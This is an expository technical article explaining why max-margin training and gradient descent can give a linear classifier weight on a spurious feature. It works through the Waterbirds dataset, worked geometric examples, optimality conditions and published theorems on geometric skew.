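# Why max-margin training can prefer a spurious feature

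## What are a margin, a max-margin classifier and a spurious feature?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the sum to choose between two classes. When one set of weights sorts every training example correctly, many others usually do too, so a training method must choose among them. Max-margin training chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. The idea dates from the 1960s and underlies the support vector machine, which was a standard machine learning tool for years. It also matters for models that aren't explicitly trained to maximize the margin, because ordinary gradient training can reach the same solution.

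A max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the widest possible gap, can put weight on a feature that merely correlates with the label in the training data, even when another feature alone would classify every training example correctly.

### Birds and backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds, a set of bird images that makes the problem easy to see. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, mallards and pelicans) from landbirds. They cut each bird out of an existing photograph and pasted it onto a new background of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

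The bird is the main feature because it should decide the label, and its relation to the label stays the same in every location. The background is a spurious feature. It correlates with the label in training, but the correlation may vanish or reverse later. Other papers call the main feature core, stable or invariant, and many call the spurious feature a shortcut.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists how many training photographs fall into each combination of bird and background. The majority group, where the background agrees with the label, has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The minority group, where it disagrees, has 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 4,555 of the 4,795 training photographs right, or 95%, but every minority photograph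 wrong.

We can't tell from those counts alone that the background is the spurious feature, because that depends on what data the classifier might meet outside the training set. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) consider all the data distributions the classifier might meet and take the classifier whose worst error across them is lowest. They call the features this classifier uses the main features and all the others spurious. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which changes in the data one expects. For example, if gulls never left the sea, a sea background would be a good sign of a gull.

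### The margin

Write an example as a list of numbers x with a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x, so its decision boundary is the set of points where w·x = 0. The product y(w·x) is the example's score, positive when the prediction is right. Dividing the score by the length of w gives a distance:

margin of an example = y(w·x) / ‖w‖

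The margin of an example is its distance from the boundary, with a minus sign if the example lies on the wrong side. Take w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and an example x = (2, 1) with label +1. The score is w · x = 10, and dividing it by the length of w gives a margin of 2. Doubling w doubles the score to 20 but leaves the margin at 2, because the boundary does not move.

The margin of a classifier is the smallest margin of any training example. If some w gives every example a positive score, the data are linearly separable, and the max-margin classifier is the separating w whose smallest distance is largest:

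maximise over w: the minimum over all n of yₙ(wxₙ) / ‖w‖, where wxₙ is the product w·xₙ

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, also gave the problem a second form, which later proofs mostly use:

minimise over w: ‖w‖, subject to yₙ(w·xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n

Rescaling w doesn't change any point's distance to the boundary, so we can scale any separating w until its lowest score is exactly 1. Its margin is then 1/‖w‖, so maximizing the margin is equivalent to finding the shortest w scaled this way.

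In the second form, every example must reach a score of at least 1, and the max-margin classifier is the one with the shortest weight vector that meets this requirement. The choice does not depend on whether a feature is the one that ought to decide the label.

The max-margin classifier depends on only a few training examples. Boser and colleagues showed that its w is a weighted sum of the examples closest to the boundary. They called these margin points supporting patterns, and most authors now call them support vectors. Deleting any other example doesn't change the classifier, and neither does copying any example a thousand times.

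### Gradient descent arrives at the same place

Most people now train classifiers by picking a loss function and running gradient descent, rather than by solving either of those problems directly. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A common choice of loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)) for an example with score s. It shrinks as the score grows but never reaches zero, so on separable data gradient descent never reaches a minimum. Making any separating w longer can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, so the loss by itself gives no reason to end up with one separating direction over another.

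Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction comes out. Their theorem covers any linearly separable dataset, any starting point, any sufficiently small fixed step size, and any smooth decreasing loss whose slope dies away exponentially, as that of the logistic loss does. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

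where ŵ is the solution of the least-norm problem above and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The first term eventually swamps the second, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of the max-margin classifier, though very slowly. The margin appears nowhere in the loss, and nobody has added a penalty on the length of w. Researchers call a preference of this kind, which comes from the training procedure and not from the objective, an implicit bias.

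This happens because the gradient gives more weight to examples with lower scores. Once scores are large, an example with score s contributes to the next step in proportion to e^(−s). Suppose one example lies at distance 1 from the boundary and another at distance 2. When w has length 1, their scores are 1 and 2, and the nearer example contributes about 2.7 times as much as the farther one. When w has length 10, their scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. As w grows, the nearest examples therefore supply almost all of the gradient. After enough steps, w is in effect a sum of these examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the form that the max-margin solution must have. This sketch assumes that the direction of w converges, and most of the proof is devoted to showing that it does.

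The theorem concerns boundaries through the origin, which matters when comparing results across papers. Adding a constant 1 to every input lets the boundary shift, but the shift then counts towards the length of w, so the result differs slightly from the usual support vector machine. Neural networks are more complicated, but *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves a counterpart of the theorem for certain two-layer networks.

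### Why anyone wanted a wide margin

In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) wanted to separate data in spaces with up to a billion dimensions. A great many boundaries in such a space fit the training set, and most of them might be useless on new data, so Cortes and Vapnik used a wide margin as a reason to trust one of them.

Boser and colleagues justified this with a thought experiment in which they leave out one training example, retrain the classifier, and test it on the omitted example. If that example was not a margin point, the boundary stays where it was and the prediction is correct. Only margin points can cause mistakes, so if m of the p training examples are margin points, repeating this for every example gives an error rate of at most m/p. Cortes and Vapnik state a corresponding bound for new data, where the expected error is at most the expected number of support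 vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound does not include the number of dimensions. Boser and colleagues add that a wide margin makes the classifier less sensitive to small errors in its weights, which mattered for hardware of limited precision.

This is a good argument when future examples come from the same source as the training set, because only then can the left-out example stand in for a future one. The bound also applies only to the average error. Suppose it were 2% for the Waterbirds dataset, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training photographs. A classifier could misclassify all of them and still satisfy the bound. If the next batch of photographs contained as many waterbirds on land as on water, the 2% bound would no longer apply.

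### Measuring the damage

Average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy. They divide the test set into groups by every combination of label and spurious feature, compute the accuracy within each group, and take the lowest. Studies in this area often use the same three datasets, and Sagawa and colleagues used all three.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender, since about 24% of the women in the training set are blond and only 2% of the men. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", so having one of these words in the second sentence is a spurious feature.

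The accuracies below come from 2019, when Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks (ResNet50 for images, BERT for text) in the ordinary way until the networks fitted the training data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
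| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks scored at least 99.9% on every group in the training set, so they had fitted the rare examples too. Whatever they used to fit those examples often failed on new cases.

The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the groups to their training proportions to get the 97.3%. CelebA has only 180 blond men in its test set, so an accuracy of around 40% for that group has a standard error of almost four percentage points. CelebA also splits less neatly than Waterbirds into majority and minority groups, because dark-haired women go against the correlation but make up 44% of the training set. This is one reason to look at all four groups separately.

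*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports the same two measures on Waterbirds and CelebA, and adds a harder test in which the mix of species within the Waterbirds minority group changes between training and testing. Most of the existing corrective methods it compares lose much of their worst-group accuracy under this change; the drop for one of them, PDE, is about 34.7%. A good worst-group score on the original test set may therefore depend partly on the particular birds in it.

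### When the spurious feature helps, and when it should not

If many of the photographs were so blurred that the bird alone gave the right answer only 80% of the time, a classifier would unsurprisingly use the background. The background would supply information that the bird lacks, so any classifier trained for accuracy on the training distribution would use both. Training the classifier to prefer a different margin would not help much, because the best possible predictor for that distribution also depends on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that much earlier theory studied situations like this one.

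In the other case, which is harder to explain, the main feature determines the label by itself. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call such a feature a perfect stable feature. Once the bird is known, the background adds no information about the label, so the best predictor on the training distribution ignores the background and remains the best when the backgrounds change. Models trained in the ordinary way still come to depend on the spurious feature, even though they could drive their training loss to zero with the main feature alone.

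Waterbirds and CelebA belong to this second case, according to Puli and colleagues, because the bird's body determines one label and the hair determines the other. That seems mostly right for a person looking at the pictures. But the 2025 study also tested on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, and where a label is wrong, the bird does not determine it. A linear classifier also receives numbers rather than the photograph, and those numbers may describe the bird less completely. MultiNLI is a more doubtful example. Sagawa and colleagues had to discard sentence pairs on which the annotators reached no consensus, which suggests that the meaning of two sentences does not always determine the label.

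A wide margin is not obviously related to the background, even in an idealised version where the main feature is perfect. Nagarajan and colleagues reduce the problem to two numbers per example. The main feature equals the label, +1 or −1. The spurious feature, the background, is +B or −B and agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, with p below 1 so that some minority examples remain. If the classifier's weight vector has length 1, with weight a on the main feature and a positive weight c on the spurious one, majority examples lie at distance a + cB from the boundary and minority examples at a − cB. The margin is the smaller of these, a − cB, and it is largest when c is zero. (A negative c only swaps the two distances.) The max-margin classifier is therefore the clean classifier, the best one that gives the spurious feature no weight, even if 99% of the backgrounds agree with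 the label.

The result is different with real images. Nagarajan and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two classes and converted them into enough numerical features for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly. They then added one more number to represent the background. The more strongly this number correlated with the label in training, the worse the max-margin classifier did on test data where the correlation was reversed.

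## Why does a spurious feature widen the margin when the main feature already separates the classes?

The clean classifier already puts every training example on its correct side, but adding a small weight on the spurious feature often moves the examples nearest the boundary farther from it. The margin depends only on those nearest examples, so moving them away widens it, even if easier examples end up closer than they were.

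### Tilting the clean classifier

Suppose the clean classifier has margin m and a weight vector scaled to length 1. The boundary is perpendicular to the weight vector, so turning the vector by an angle θ toward the spurious feature tilts the boundary by the same angle. The new weight vector is cos θ times the old one plus sin θ times a unit vector along the spurious feature.

Each training example has a distance d from the clean boundary. It also has a spurious contribution s, the value of its spurious feature multiplied by its label, which is positive when the feature agrees with the label. After the turn, the example lies at distance

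d cos θ + s sin θ

For a small angle θ (in radians), sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1 − θ²/2. A margin point starts at d = m, so the turn adds about sθ to its distance from the boundary and subtracts about mθ²/2. With m = 1, s = 2 and a turn of one degree, it adds 0.035 and subtracts 0.00015. If s is positive for every margin point, a small enough turn moves all of them away from the boundary.

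The other examples have what *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls slack, meaning they lie strictly beyond the margin. Some may have a negative s and move closer to the boundary, but they all start farther away than m. Because there are finitely many of them, a small enough turn leaves them all beyond m, and the smallest distance in the training set increases. Some classifier that uses the spurious feature therefore has a larger margin than the best one that doesn't, so the max-margin classifier must use the spurious feature.

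The turn can be large. A margin point stays farther from the decision boundary than it started as long as tan(θ/2) < s/m, which allows a turn of more than 120 degrees when m = 1 and s = 2. In that case, the examples with slack limit the turn.

### An example with two features

Suppose we describe each bird photograph with two numbers, (main, spurious). The main number measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and the spurious number is 2 for a water background and −2 for land. Waterbirds have the label +1. One waterbird is hard to recognise and appears over water, at (1, 2), and another is obvious and appears over land, at (5, −2). The landbirds, with label −1, have the opposite coordinates, with a hard one over land at (−1, −2) and an obvious one over water at (−5, 2). The sign of the main number always gives the right label.

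The clean classifier points in the direction (1, 0). The hard birds lie at distance 1 from its boundary and the obvious birds at distance 5, so its margin is 1. Turning it through θ puts the hard birds at cos θ + 2 sin θ and the obvious birds at 5 cos θ − 2 sin θ:

| Turn toward the background | Distance of the hard birds | Distance of the obvious birds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
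| 10° | 1.33 | 4.58 | 1.33 |
| 30° | 1.87 | 3.33 | 1.87 |
| 45° | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 60° | 2.23 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The margin grows until the two distances are equal, at 45 degrees. Past that angle, the obvious birds are nearest to the boundary, and turning further brings them closer, so the margin shrinks. The max-margin direction is therefore (1, 1)/√2, which puts equal weight on bird and background. Its margin is 3/√2, or about 2.12, more than twice the clean margin.

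The two classifiers disagree on a hard-to-recognise waterbird over land, at (1, −2). The clean classifier gets it right, at distance 1. The max-margin classifier puts it at a signed distance of (1 − 2)/√2, about −0.71, and classifies it as a landbird. The training set contained a hard-to-recognise waterbird and a waterbird over land, but none that was both.

The background agrees with the label in two of these four photographs and disagrees in the other two, so it doesn't correlate with the label. Adding 98 more copies of each hard bird would raise the agreement to 99%, but copies don't change a max-margin classifier, so the tilt would stay at 45 degrees. The tilt in this example comes entirely from the positions of the data points.

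If we replace (5, −2) with (1, −2), and change its mirror image to match, the birds over the unusual background become as hard to recognise as the rest. This gives the four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues with B = 2, so the margin falls back to 1 and the background gets no weight. They illustrate the tilt with data in which the nearest minority example lies farther from the clean boundary than the nearest majority example, as (5, −2) did before the change. They call this difference a geometric skew.

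### The nearest point of the convex hull

The same result can be shown geometrically without using angles. If we multiply every example by its label, a correct classifier gives each of the resulting signed points a positive score. The four photographs become two signed points, (1, 2) and (5, −2), each occurring twice. The convex hull of the signed points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For two points, it is the line segment between them.

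The max-margin direction runs from the origin to the nearest point p of this hull, and the margin equals its distance from the origin, ‖p‖. Every signed example q satisfies q·p ≥ ‖p‖², since otherwise a small step from p toward q would come closer to the origin. A weight vector in the direction of p therefore keeps every example at distance ‖p‖ or more from the decision boundary. No other direction gives a larger margin, because p scores at most ‖p‖ under any weight vector of length 1. Since p is a weighted average of signed examples, at least one of them scores no more than p does.

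The segment from (1, 2) to (5, −2) lies on the line where the coordinates sum to 3. Its nearest point to the origin is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 2.12. This point is seven eighths of (1, 2) plus one eighth of (5, −2). When (1, −2) replaces (5, −2), the segment becomes vertical and its nearest point is its midpoint, (1, 0). The hull is now symmetric about the main axis, so its nearest point lies on that axis.

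A clean classifier ignores the spurious coordinate, which is equivalent to projecting the hull of the signed points onto the main features. Projection can move points closer to the origin but never farther away, so adding a feature can never narrow the maximum margin. The margin stays the same only when the point of the full hull nearest to the origin has a spurious coordinate of zero.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, show that gradient descent in effect searches for this nearest point. With the exponential loss, e^(−s) for an example with score s, each step adds to the weights a multiple of an average of the signed points, in which low-scoring examples count for more. They prove that, for suitable step sizes, this average never gets longer and its length approaches the smallest possible value, which is the maximum margin. In the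 example, starting from zero weights, the two signed points count equally and their average is (3, 0), so the first step gives the spurious feature no weight. The hard birds then have lower scores than the obvious ones, so their share of the average eventually rises to seven eighths, and the average approaches (1.5, 1.5).

All this assumes a boundary through the origin. If the boundary can shift, the hulls of the two classes replace the single hull. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) describes the max-margin direction as pointing between the two hulls. This direction runs between their nearest points, and the distance between those points is twice the margin, according to a lemma in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). In the bird example, the points (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) are a nearest pair, 4.24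 apart, so letting the boundary shift would not change the result.

### From the tilt to a theorem

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, turned the tilting argument into a general result. Their version for an ordinary classifier, Lemma B.1, has four assumptions:

- Training does not alter the features, and each feature is either a main feature or a spurious one.
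- The main features alone separate the two classes.
- On the margin points of the clean classifier, the spurious features alone also separate the two classes.
- The boundary passes through the origin.

Under these assumptions, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious features a nonzero weight.

Lemma 3.1 gives the same result for a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to the internal representation of a fixed model. Suppose the probe is trained to detect the background, so it should use the features that describe the background rather than those that describe the bird. If the bird features also predict the background correctly on the clean probe's margin points, the max-margin probe will use them too, which is a problem for methods that rely on a probe to remove a concept from a model.

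One proof covers both lemmas. Kumar and colleagues scale the clean weight vector w so that its margin points score exactly 1. They choose a vector v of length 1 in the spurious features that classifies all those margin points correctly, which the third assumption makes possible. Then they mix the two:

c(x) = α (w·x_main) + ‖w‖ √(1 − α²) (v·x_spurious), with α between 0 and 1

Here α plays the part of cos θ. The mixed weight vector always has the same length as w, so an example with a higher score also lies farther from the boundary. A margin point with spurious contribution s along v scores above 1 when

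α > (1 − k²)/(1 + k²), where k = ‖w‖ s

Because ‖w‖ = 1/m, this is the condition tan(θ/2) < s/m in another form. The right-hand side is below 1 for any positive k, however small. Kumar and colleagues derive further lower bounds on α for the examples with slack and conclude that any α between the largest bound and 1 gives a wider margin than the clean classifier. (One of these bounds itself depends on α, but continuity is enough, because each of those scores approaches its clean value, which exceeds 1, as α approaches 1.)

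The first assumption is weaker in one respect than it looks. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that rotating the whole feature space doesn't affect these training methods, so the main and spurious parts only have to be perpendicular. Requiring fixed features is more restrictive, because it excludes networks that learn their features during training. In other respects, Kumar and colleagues assume less than Nagarajan and colleagues did. They let spurious features take any values and depend on the main features within a class, and they don't require the clean weight vector to grow longer as the training set grows.

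Kumar and colleagues call the third assumption "spurious correlation", which is a little misleading because it concerns only the margin points. It holds in the bird example even though the background and the label are uncorrelated over the four photographs. It can fail for a single spurious feature that agrees with the label in 99% of the training set, if the feature disagrees on one margin point and agrees on the others. The assumption is easier to meet with many spurious features, because if the spurious parts of the margin points are linearly independent, some v makes them all contribute positively, whatever their labels.

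### When the condition is also necessary

Kumar and colleagues prove in an appendix that their third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient when there is only one main feature. In that case, the max-margin classifier uses the spurious features only if those features correctly classify every margin point of the clean classifier.

Suppose both classifiers are scaled so that their lowest score is 1. The max-margin weight vector can't be longer than the clean one, so any weight it puts on spurious features leaves less for the main feature. Every margin point that scored exactly 1 from the main feature now gets less than 1 from it, and the spurious features must make up the difference with a positive contribution. The replacement with (1, −2) produced a clean classifier because (1, 2) and (1, −2) were both margin points, and the background matched the label for only one of them.

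The published proof is longer and uses pairs of margin points that no spurious direction can classify correctly together. With several spurious features, those pairs don't cover every case. For example, if three signed points have spurious parts at 120 degrees to one another, a spurious direction can classify any two of them correctly, but not all three. The argument from a single margin point avoids this gap, so the result still holds.

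With two or more main features, the condition is no longer necessary. For example, suppose the signed points are (1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, −1), where the first two numbers are main features and the third is spurious. The clean classifier has weights (1, 0) on the main features, and both points lie at distance 1 from its boundary. The spurious feature agrees with the label on one point and disagrees on the other, so Lemma B.1 does not apply. But the nearest point to the origin on the segment between them is (1, −0.4, 0.2), at a distance of about 1.095, so the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature. The spurious weight moves the point (1, −1, −1) closer to the boundary, but a negative weight on the second main feature moves it away by more.

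### An exact test

Whether the clean classifier remains optimal depends on how strongly each margin point determines it. Soudry and colleagues set out the optimality conditions for a boundary through the origin. A weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 is the max-margin solution exactly when

w = Σ λₙ yₙxₙ, with every λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 for every example that scores above 1

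The coefficients λₙ are called multipliers. Suppose w is the clean solution, with zeros in its spurious part. The condition then splits into two:

main features: Σ λₙ yₙxₙ,main = w_main

spurious features: Σ λₙ yₙxₙ,spurious = 0

The clean problem, which contains only the main features, always has multipliers that satisfy the equation for the main features. The spurious features add a second equation, which requires the spurious contributions of the margin points to cancel. The clean classifier therefore remains the max-margin classifier if and only if some valid multipliers for the clean problem also satisfy this second equation.

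In the original bird example, only the hard birds are margin points. The background agrees with the label on both, so their contributions are all positive and cannot cancel. After the replacement, the signed points (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same main feature, so any non-negative multipliers that add up to 1 solve the clean problem. Setting each to one half makes the background cancel, so the clean classifier still has the largest margin. In the example with three features, the main features require both multipliers to be one half, and the spurious sum is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If the point (1, −1, −1) were (1, −1, −3) instead, the sum would be zero and the max-margin classifier would be clean.

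Lemma B.1 follows from this test. If every margin point has a positive spurious contribution along some direction, the sum can't be zero, because the multipliers are non-negative and not all zero. When the multipliers are unique and there is one spurious feature, the sum also gives the sign of that feature's weight. A positive sum means a small positive weight on the feature allows a shorter weight vector, and so a wider margin.

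Soudry and colleagues prove that the multipliers are unique for almost all datasets. When features vary continuously, the spurious sum therefore has a single value, which would be exactly zero only by coincidence. The four-point dataset is simple but atypical, because its main feature has the same size in every example. All the examples tie for nearest to the boundary, so the multipliers can be divided between the majority and minority so that the background cancels.

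If the boundary can shift, the multipliers must also have the same total in each class. The test then compares the spurious feature's average over each class's margin points, weighted by the multipliers. The clean classifier remains optimal only if some valid choice of multipliers makes these averages equal.

When the background takes only the values B and −B, each majority example contributes B and each minority example contributes −B. To meet the test, the majority margin points and the minority margin points must therefore have the same total multiplier, with or without a shift in the boundary. A few minority margin points with large multipliers can balance many majority ones, so group sizes alone don't determine whether the test is met.

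### A nonzero weight can be harmless

A spurious weight above zero doesn't necessarily cause mistakes. Go back to the birds and move the obvious waterbird over land gradually from (1, −2) to (5, −2), with its mirror image moving to match. The max-margin classifier changes as follows:

| Waterbird over land in training | Spurious weight divided by main weight | Training margin | Distance of a waterbird at (1, −2) |
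|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1.1, −2) | 0.025 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| (2, −2) | 0.25 | 1.46 | 0.49 |
| (3, −2) | 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.00 |
| (5, −2) | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |

The background gets some weight as soon as the training example moves away from (1, −2), but the classifier doesn't misclassify the hard waterbird over land until the example has passed (3, −2). At (1.1, −2), the spurious weight is one fortieth of the main weight and barely affects the test bird. Lemma B.1 applies equally to all four lower rows.

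Reversing an example's background lowers its score by twice what the background contributed, so it causes a mistake only if the background contributed more than the main features did. The proof of Lemma B.1 shows that some tilted classifier has a wider margin than the clean one. An arbitrarily small tilt is enough for that, so the proof doesn't establish whether the background contributes enough to cause mistakes. Nagarajan and colleagues do bound the size of the spurious weight, but under stronger assumptions about the data.

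The exact test can't distinguish harmful features from harmless ones either. Suppose the extra feature is a random number drawn separately for each example, with no relation to the label. If the multipliers are unique, its contributions will almost never cancel exactly, so the max-margin classifier will almost always give it some weight. With many margin points, the contributions largely cancel and the weight tends to be small. A nonzero weight is therefore weak evidence that the classifier depends on the feature in any way that matters.

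Whether the tilt reduces accuracy also depends on the test data. Suppose a photograph of a waterbird over water is so poor that the bird's main feature drops to −0.5. The clean classifier labels it a landbird, while the classifier that weights bird and background equally labels it correctly, because the background contributes 2 and −0.5 + 2 is positive. If the new photographs pair birds with backgrounds as the training set did, the wider margin can improve accuracy. The same weights cause mistakes when hard-to-recognise waterbirds appear over land.

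## Which properties of the data make the classifier rely on the spurious feature?

The tilt in the bird example depended on both hard-to-recognise birds appearing over their usual backgrounds. In a dataset like Waterbirds, where the backgrounds come from other photographs, a blurred gull is about as likely as a sharp one to end up over land. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the max-margin classifier can rely on the background even then. The minority group is smaller, so it usually contains fewer difficult birds, and this alone can produce the tilt.

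### Five constraints on the task

To isolate this effect, they defined a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks. The tasks meet five constraints, each of which excludes a simpler reason for failure:

1. The main features determine the label in every distribution the classifier might meet. Otherwise the spurious feature can supply missing information, as the background did for the blurred photographs.
2. The main features have the same distribution in training and testing. Without this constraint, a classifier can fail even if it has no spurious feature to use. Suppose the true boundary is at −0.5 and the training examples lie at ±2 and ±3. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, so a positive test example at −0.4 falls on the wrong side.
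3. Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the main features. If the two always added up to 1 in one class and −1 in the other, the max-margin boundary would run parallel to those two lines and give both features equal weight.
4. There is one spurious feature, and in training it takes only the values B and −B. With many weak spurious features, their sum can agree with the label on every training example, which leaves no minority group.
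5. The main and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, or become separate after a rotation. Suppose instead that the first coordinate is the label y and the second is y + s, where s is a spurious value of ±0.5. The second coordinate always has the right sign, so the max-margin classifier uses it and becomes sensitive to s.

These excluded failures are easy to produce. To break the fourth constraint, Nagarajan and colleagues gave images of handwritten digits a second channel of spurious pixels. Each of these pixels agreed with the label only 55% of the time in one part of the training data and 60% in the other. When they reversed all of these pixels at test time, accuracy fell to zero.

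The symmetric four-point dataset meets all five constraints, yet its max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. This is because the main feature separates the minority group no more easily than the majority. In real photographs, by contrast, some birds are harder to recognise than others.

### How a small group becomes an easy group

Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to the main features alone, using training sets of increasing size. Larger training sets required longer weight vectors to give every example a score of at least 1, so the clean margin, which is 1 divided by this length, shrank. A new example can never shorten the weight vector, because it only adds a requirement. The vector gets longer in real data because some new examples lie closer to the boundary than any before. In the four-point dataset, its length stays at 1 because new examples repeat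 old ones.

Under the third constraint, the minority and majority groups differ in size but not in the kind of bird they contain. The minority group is therefore like a small random sample of the birds, and separating it usually takes a shorter weight vector than separating the full training set. ‖w_all‖ is the norm (length) of the weight vector that the main features need to score every training example at least 1, and ‖w_min‖ is the norm they need for the minority group alone. Nagarajan and colleagues measure geometric skew by the gap between these two norms.

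Suppose ‖w_all‖ is 10, ‖w_min‖ is 2 and B is 1. The clean classifier has norm 10. If the weights that fit the minority group also put every majority example on its correct side, even barely, we can use them to build a classifier with a smaller norm. Doubling these weights gives the minority examples scores of at least 2 and the majority examples scores of at least 0. Adding a spurious weight of 1 then raises every majority score by 1 and lowers every minority score by 1. Every example now scores at least 1, and the norm is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1, so the margin grows from 0.10 to 0.24.

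The construction requires the minority weights to classify the majority examples correctly. The formal proof therefore defines a second minority norm as the length of the shortest weight vector that scores the minority examples at least 1 and the majority examples at least 0. Nagarajan and colleagues found that this norm was about the same as ‖w_min‖ on the digits and on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

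### Bounds on the spurious weight

Their Theorem 1 turns this comparison into limits on the spurious weight w_sp. For an easy-to-learn task with B = 1, and with r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖, the informal version is

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

In the same example, both limits follow from comparing norms. If w_sp is below 1, the main features must supply a score of at least 1 − w_sp on every example, which takes a norm of at least 10(1 − w_sp). The max-margin classifier has a norm of at most 4.1, so w_sp must be at least 0.59. For the upper limit, the spurious feature lowers the scores of minority examples by w_sp, so the main features must supply 1 + w_sp there. That takes a norm of at least 2(1 + w_sp), which cannot exceed 10, so w_sp is at most 4.

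The informal theorem gives a lower limit of only 0.11 for this example, where r = 0.2. The difference comes from a slip in the appendix. The formal lower bound reads B·w_sp ≥ 1 − 2√(r + c²), where c = 1/(2B‖w_all‖), but the algebra in the proof produces r² under the root instead of r. Because r is below 1, the printed bound is still true, only weaker than it needs to be. The table compares the two when c is negligible, with negative lower bounds replaced by zero:

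| ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ | Lower bound as stated | Lower bound from the proof | Upper bound as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 99 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

As stated, the lower bound gives no information once the ratio reaches one quarter, and the sharper version gives none from one half upward. The upper bound is very loose at small ratios. Nagarajan and colleagues say they didn't try to make the bounds tight, and the upper bound is easy to improve. Its proof leaves the spurious weight out of the norm. Including it gives a squared norm of at least (1 + w_sp)²‖w_min‖² + w_sp² when B = 1, while the construction above has a squared norm of 4‖w_min‖² + 1. The first expression exceeds the second whenever w_sp is above 1. If the two minority norms are equal, the spurious weight therefore never exceeds 1, whatever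 the ratio.

The constant c matters when B‖w_all‖ is small. Take two examples, (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. There is no minority group, so r is zero and the informal theorem requires a spurious weight of at least 1. The max-margin classifier has weights (0.5, 0.5), so this bound fails. The formal bound, with c = 1/2, only requires a weight of at least zero, which holds. The formal lower bound also requires the minority norm to be less than about half the norm that the majority group needs, and the upper bound requires the minority norm to be no larger than the majority norm.

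The proof does not use the third constraint, so the bounds also apply to the earlier bird example, where the waterbirds are at (1, 2) and (5, −2). In that example, r = 0.2, B = 2 and ‖w_all‖ = 1. The actual value of B·w_sp is 0.67, and the sharper lower bound is 0.36.

A majority margin point scores 1, so reversing its background makes the classifier misclassify it when B·w_sp exceeds one half. When c is negligible, the sharper lower bound guarantees that B·w_sp exceeds one half for any ratio below one quarter. As the correlation in the training data strengthens, the minority group shrinks and the ratio falls, which fits the decline in accuracy that Nagarajan and colleagues measured.

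### The experiments

In the experiment closest to the theorem, which used handwritten digits, a stronger correlation between the spurious feature and the label in training led to worse test accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues split the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They multiplied each image's 784 pixel values by a random matrix and set negative results to zero, which gave 50,000 main features, more than enough to separate training sets of up to 6,400 images. The spurious feature was ±100, about a tenth of the length of the main feature vector, and its agreement with the label in training ranged from 50% to 100%. Accuracy also dropped on two classes of CIFAR10, and on both datasets the clean norm grew with the number of training images.

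They then trained ResNets, a common type of image network, on photographs from all ten classes of CIFAR10 with coloured lines added. The colour of the lines indicated the correct class in half the training images and a random wrong class in the rest. Test accuracy dropped by about 10% or more when the correlation disappeared. They attribute this to the same difference in norms, but a margin is not well defined for such a network, so they measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with the size of the training set under a fixed learning rate but levelled off under a decaying one, so it depends on the training schedule as well as the data.

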